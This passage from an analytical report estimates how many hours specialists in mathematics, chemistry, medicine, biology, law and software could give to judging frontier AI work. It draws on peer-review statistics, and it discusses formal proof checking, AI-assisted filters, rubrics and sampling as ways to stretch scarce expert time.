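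Other registered experts are no longer available at any price. Someone who signed up while looking for work may remain in the network for years after finding a job. A contractor whose project ended in March can still appear in a count of people hired that year. A chemist who works six hours a week for each of two vendors is counted twice as an active contractor. Adding up the hours each vendor pays for avoids this double counting, because the chemist's twelve hours enter the total once.

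Experts' willingness to do this work also depends on the job market. The vendors have recruited heavily among highly educated people who can't find enough other work, as beSpacific's extract describes. In August 2025 Handshake found that job postings on its site had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per posting had risen by 26%. If hiring recovers, some of today's contractors will leave, and those with the scarcest skills will probably find it easiest to leave.

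Vendors also recruit unevenly across countries. Angelo reports that 80% of the contractors Mercor hired in 2025 were based in the United States, although most of the world's researchers live elsewhere. Even if a platform has few Chinese or Brazilian chemists, many more might take the work if a vendor offered it in their language and could pay them easily.

Experts who turn down a vendor may still be willing to oversee AI work in other ways. Many of MathSciNet's volunteer reviewers might refuse to grade chatbot answers at $95 an hour but gladly spend a month on an AI-written proof in their own subject. No vendor's figures would include these reviewers or their hours.

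## From headcounts to hours of expert oversight

Specialists in the six fields could plausibly give about 43 million hours a year to judging frontier AI work, roughly a quarter of the time all researchers give to journal peer review. Lawyers and software developers would supply 85% of those hours. Mathematicians would supply about 460,000 hours, enough for two mathematicians to judge each of 11,500 papers. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of six, mainly because nobody knows what share of qualified people would agree to do the work.

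### The conversion

Two formulas turn a headcount into an amount of work:

hours a year = qualified people × participation rate × hours a week × weeks a year

items judged a year = hours a year / (hours per judgment × judges per item)

Suppose a field has 5,000 qualified people and 20% of them take part. If these 1,000 specialists each give 2 hours a week for 46 weeks, they supply 92,000 hours. If each item needs two judges and each judge spends 5 hours on it, they can judge 9,200 items.

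The number of weeks hardly matters, because any realistic figure is between 40 and 48. The other inputs are much less certain.

### Who takes part, and for how long

Among activities with long records, journal refereeing is the most similar to expert oversight. Silverchair, a publishing technology company, analysed eight years of activity in the manuscript system ScholarOne and found that editors now send 4.5 invitations for every review they secure, nearly twice as many as in 2018. This means about 22% of invitations lead to a review.

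The share of review requests that are accepted can be lower than the share of specialists who review, since someone can refuse four requests and accept the fifth. Austrian social scientists who answered a survey for *The political economy of academic publishing* received about 16.7 requests each in 2019 and wrote 7.55 reviews. They turned down more than half of the requests, yet 95% had reviewed at some point in their careers.

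*The Global Burden of Journal Peer Review in the Biomedical Literature* (Kovanis, Porcher and colleagues, 2016) estimates from a model that biomedical journals needed 1.8 million reviewers in 2015. That was 28% of everyone who published a biomedical paper that year, or 86% of those who were first or last author on one. The share of qualified researchers needed as reviewers therefore depends heavily on who counts as qualified.

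Researchers have a professional duty to referee papers but not to check AI output, so fewer may agree to check it, though good pay could persuade more to do so. The estimates below assume that 5%, 20% or 50% agree. Rates probably also differ by region. Reviewers in East and Southeast Asia accept invitations more often than those in the United States, Britain and Western Europe, according to NISO (2026), a publishing standards body, but Mercor has recruited mostly in the United States.

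On average, reviewers spend little time reviewing. Kovanis and colleagues estimate that 1.8 million biomedical reviewers spent 63.4 million hours on it in a year, which is 35 hours each, or about 45 minutes a week. The Austrians spent 7.35 hours on each review, which comes to 1.2 hours a week. But the busiest 5% of biomedical reviewers spent at least 13% of their research time on reviewing, which is more than 5 hours a week for a full-time researcher. Mercor's contractors work about ten hours a week, but they signed up because they wanted paid work. The estimates use 1, 2 and 5 hours a week.

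Physicians and lawyers have no comparable record. Most American physicians who do any research give it a tenth of their time or less, or at most four hours of a forty-hour week. Two hours for oversight therefore seems possible. Many lawyers charge by the hour, so an hour of oversight may replace an hour of paid work. The estimates apply the same rates to both professions for lack of anything better.

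### How long one judgment takes

In most sciences a referee spends about six hours on a review. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, found surveys with typical times of 5, 6 and 8.5 hours, all based on reviewers' recollection. Individual reviews vary much more than these averages. In a poll by SciPinion, a company that organises expert panels, 41% of respondents typically spent 2 to 4 hours and 31% spent 4 to 8, while 15% spent 8 to 16 and 7% spent longer on some papers.

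Refereeing a paper takes longer in mathematics. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 people who worked for publishers. They usually spent eight to ten hours on a paper, but one said that 50 hours was "not unusual", and another had once spent about six weeks doing nothing but refereeing a single paper. Because the work is so heavy, most mathematics journals ask for only one report.

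Even ten hours isn't enough for a full check. Referees look for the steps where a proof could fail and read those closely, but often trust the routine parts, especially if the author has a good record. Rowland, who has refereed more than 90 papers, writes in *How to referee a math paper* (2024) that he can usually spare only a few days or, "more realistically, hours", and usually can't certify that a paper is correct.

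First Proof allows a rough estimate of how long experts take to referee AI-written proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues brought the referees together for two days. If all 30 worked eight hours a day, they spent 480 hours on 78 to 117 reports, or 4 to 6 hours per report. Some may also have worked outside the meeting. The proofs were short, and a referee can reject a hopeless one quickly.

A referee can't rely on an AI system's reputation the way Greiffenhagen's editors describe, and the systems in First Proof often passed over the hardest steps. The middle case for mathematics is therefore 20 hours, about twice the usual refereeing time. The low case is 50 hours and the high case is 8. For the other fields, the low case is 16 hours, the middle case 6 and the high case 3. These times are assumptions for law and software, since refereeing surveys don't cover contracts or code.

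### The six fields

Only some of the people counted so far could judge new work. The low case assumes that 12% could, close to the share of mathematicians who review for MathSciNet or zbMATH Open. The middle case assumes 25%, as for number theory, and the high case assumes 40%.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share able to judge new work | 12% | 25% | 40% |
| Participation rate | 5% | 20% | 50% |
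| Hours a week, for 46 weeks | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Hours per judgment, mathematics | 50 | 20 | 8 |
| Hours per judgment, other fields | 16 | 6 | 3 |

Each item has two judges, except in law, where there are three so that a majority can decide. In the table below, the low column combines all the low inputs, and the high column combines all the high ones.

| Field and starting group | People in the group (low / middle / high) | Hours a year, middle | Items judged a year, low | Middle | High |
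|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: active researchers in mathematics proper | 50,000 / 100,000 / 180,000 | 460,000 | 140 | 11,500 | 520,000 |
| Chemistry: researchers | 150,000 / 300,000 / 450,000 | 1.4 million | 1,300 | 115,000 | 3.5 million |
| Medicine: physicians who give research over a tenth of their time | 175,000 / 350,000 / 700,000 | 1.6 million | 1,500 | 134,000 | 5.4 million |
| Biology: researchers | 400,000 / 650,000 / 1 million | 3.0 million | 3,500 | 249,000 | 7.7 million |
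| Law: lawyers with over 20 years' experience | 2 / 3 / 4 million | 13.8 million | 11,500 | 767,000 | 20 million |
| Software: experienced code reviewers | 4 / 5 / 6 million | 23 million | 34,500 | 1.9 million | 46 million |

The range for law comes from multiplying the world's 8 to 12 million lawyers by the share who are experienced, which is 24% in Brazil and 33% in New Zealand. In software, the middle case gives 1.25 million qualified people, slightly above the earlier guess of a million.

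The estimates depend most on the participation rate, which changes them by a factor of ten between the low and high cases. Time per judgment changes them by a factor of five or six, and hours per week by a factor of five. Headcounts matter less, changing the estimates by a factor of 1.5 in software and 4 in medicine. Surveying a few hundred qualified people in each field about whether they would do this work, and for how many hours, would improve the estimates more than a better count of researchers.

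In the middle case, refereeing all 722 papers in the October release would take 6% of mathematicians' hours for the year. But such work arrives unevenly, and the average branch of number theory, with about 55 judges, has only about 1,000 hours a year, enough for 25 papers.

People also use AI in their own papers. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 1,712 mathematics manuscripts with substantive AI use in a sample covering March to August 2026. At that rate, two full judgments of each manuscript would take about 30% of the hours in the middle case. The 2,764 authors have presumably checked some of this work already, but the total number of manuscripts is larger than the sample.

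If the world has 7 million specialist physicians who can check routine treatment advice, and 20% of them give two hours a week, they supply 129 million hours a year. Assuming one doctor spends 15 minutes on each answer, they could check about 515 million answers a year, or only one for every sixteen people in the world.

### Compared with the hours that go into peer review

Aczel and colleagues estimated that reviewers worldwide spent 130.8 million hours on journal articles in 2020. They assumed three reviews for each of 4.7 million published articles and two for each of 3.8 million rejected submissions. That made 21.8 million reviews, at six hours each. The total equals about 71,000 full-time jobs at 1,840 working hours a year. They describe it as almost 15,000 years, which counts 24 hours of work every day.

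No newer worldwide estimate seems to exist. Kovanis and colleagues cite long-term growth of 3% to 3.5% a year in journals and articles. If that growth continued, peer review would take about 160 million hours in 2026. Aczel and colleagues consider their own figure an underestimate, because they chose cautious inputs and no database covers every journal.

Compared with journal peer review, the middle case looks reasonable for research. Biologists and research physicians would give 4.6 million hours to AI oversight, which is 7% of the time that biomedical reviewers gave to journals in 2015. In the high case they would give 78 million hours, more than all the time those reviewers gave. Researchers could hardly volunteer that much time on top of their current refereeing. They would need pay, time off from other duties, or fewer journal papers to review.

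### What such wide ranges can support

One could object that multiplying this many uncertain numbers produces only false precision. In mathematics the high case is 3,750 times the low case, and a figure of 11,500 papers looks far more exact than the guesses behind it.

The objection is right about the figure, but the extremes are very unlikely, since every input would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they combine as

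combined factor = exp(√((ln *f*₁)² + (ln *f*₂)² + …))

where each *f* is the factor by which one input could be wrong. For mathematics, the five inputs could be too high by factors of 2, 2.1, 4, 2 and 2.5, which combine to about 8. In the other direction they combine to about 6. That gives a range of roughly 1,500 to 67,000 papers a year. The range would be wider if the errors were related, for example if a lack of pay reduced both the number of people who agree and the hours they give.

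Even a range this wide is enough to answer some questions. If AI companies published a batch as large as October's every day, mathematicians would face 263,500 papers a year, four times the top of the range, and there would be too few judges. The October results took so little computing that a lack of it wouldn't prevent this. If the companies published a batch that size every week, there would be 37,500 papers a year, which is within the range, so nobody can say whether there would be enough judges.

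Comparisons between fields are more reliable than the totals. If only 10% of people take part instead of 20%, every field's hours halve and the ratios stay the same. Mathematicians can judge far fewer items than specialists in any other field here, about a tenth as many as chemists. Software has the most capacity but also very high demand. The Linux kernel takes in about 14,000 changes every couple of months. That is more items than mathematicians could judge in a year, although most kernel changes are much smaller than a paper.

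### Letting a program check the proof

Machine-checked proofs greatly reduce how much a person has to read. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science, each with a complete proof in Lean. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the files. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes. The formal statements, which a person still has to compare with the original problems, took up 55.6 kilobytes, or 0.26% of the total.

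Human reading time falls much less than that. The statements contain 218 definitions written specially for them, although Lean's shared library has versions, already examined by mathematicians, of many standard notions. A reader must check that each new definition means what specialists think it means. The statement about the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, has 40 new definitions, including its own version of a Turing machine, while a statement about Ramsey numbers needs only three. Using library definitions wherever possible would save experts a lot of work.

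Small differences in wording can change a theorem. Kallel and El Louadi describe a case from work on the Kepler conjecture in which a bound on density included a constant that could vary from one packing of spheres to another. The intended theorem needed a single constant for all packings. A proof checker would accept a correct proof of either version.

The disputed result in the August batch, on Connes's rigidity conjecture, shows how uncertain the saving is. Its formal statement is 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that the right reader could read it in an afternoon but would need days to certify its meaning. If a careful referee needs 20 hours for an ordinary proof, an afternoon is a fifth of the time, while two or three days saves nothing. Four weeks after publication, no qualified specialist had publicly settled what the statement meant. OpenAI's records listed the formalization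 as reviewed by AI agents.

Kallel and El Louadi, a consultant and a management academic, go further and argue that no machine could ever check whether a formal statement matches an informal question. They reason that a program would need a formal version of the question to make the comparison, and someone would have to check that version too. This rules out a formal proof that the statement is faithful, but not an AI model that reads the statement as a mathematician would and is usually right. Someone would still have to measure how often the model was wrong.

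### AI assistance for judges

AI systems can also discard bad work before an expert sees it. *QED* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs and passes them to an AI checker. In one configuration, the checker accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and specialists then accepted all 17. If the specialists would otherwise have read all 214, the checker reduced their reading by 92%.

The true saving was probably smaller. The 214 candidates came from only 18 research projects, so many were presumably repeated attempts that nobody would have sent to a specialist. The checker could also be wrong about as many as 16% of the proofs it accepts and still have a 5% chance of getting all 17 cases right. The published comparison covers only accepted proofs, so it doesn't show how many good ones the checker rejected. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a filter that aims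 to avoid rejecting valid proofs by proposing possible errors in one step and testing whether they are real in a separate step.

Experts also have to check whether such tools work. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) assessed proofs with an AI pipeline, with and without a human expert, and used the human verdicts as the standard for the automatic ones. Some of the complete proofs came from amateurs, which suggests that the technology that helps judges will also bring them more submissions.

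Mathematicians who work with AI report that they still do a lot of checking. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), which settles a question about a machine-learning algorithm, reports that asking models to criticise the proposed solution reduced false claims but didn't catch every error. The collaboration mostly moved human effort from producing arguments to verifying them. The proof in *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) went through two outside AI-assisted audits, but its author states that these don't replace a line-by-line human check, which was still incomplete.

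In software, automated tests filter out code that plainly fails before review, but a person still has to decide whether a change is worth making. GitHub's AI reviewer sped up only the review of people's own submissions.

### Rubrics, samples and shared verdicts

A rubric, a set of grading criteria like HealthBench's, saves more time the more often a model applies it. HealthBench took an estimated 5,000 hours to build. Grading 20 models' answers to its 5,000 conversations by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take 25,000 hours, so the rubric would save four-fifths of the time. Physicians still need to grade some answers themselves to check whether the model applies the criteria correctly and to find errors nobody anticipated.

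Sampling can save far more time when the aim is to learn how often a system is wrong. If about 5% of a system's proposed chemical syntheses have a serious flaw, a random sample of about 460 can estimate that rate to within two percentage points, whether there are ten thousand proposals or a million. If two chemists each spend six hours on every proposal they check, the sample would take about 5,500 hours, compared with 12 million for a million proposals. But if one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 460 has less than a 5% chance of including even one. Sampling also suits theorems poorly, because mathematicians who build on a theorem need to know whether that particular one is true.

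Judges can also avoid repeating one another's work. Journals often commission new reviews of a paper that another journal has already rejected. Aczel and colleagues estimated that passing the old reviews to the next journal would free about 28 million hours a year by saving one review per published article. That is more than four times the hours that mathematicians, chemists, biologists and physicians who do research would together give to AI oversight in the middle case. AI developers could save some of the same experts' time by publishing the reports they commission, including those on failed proofs.
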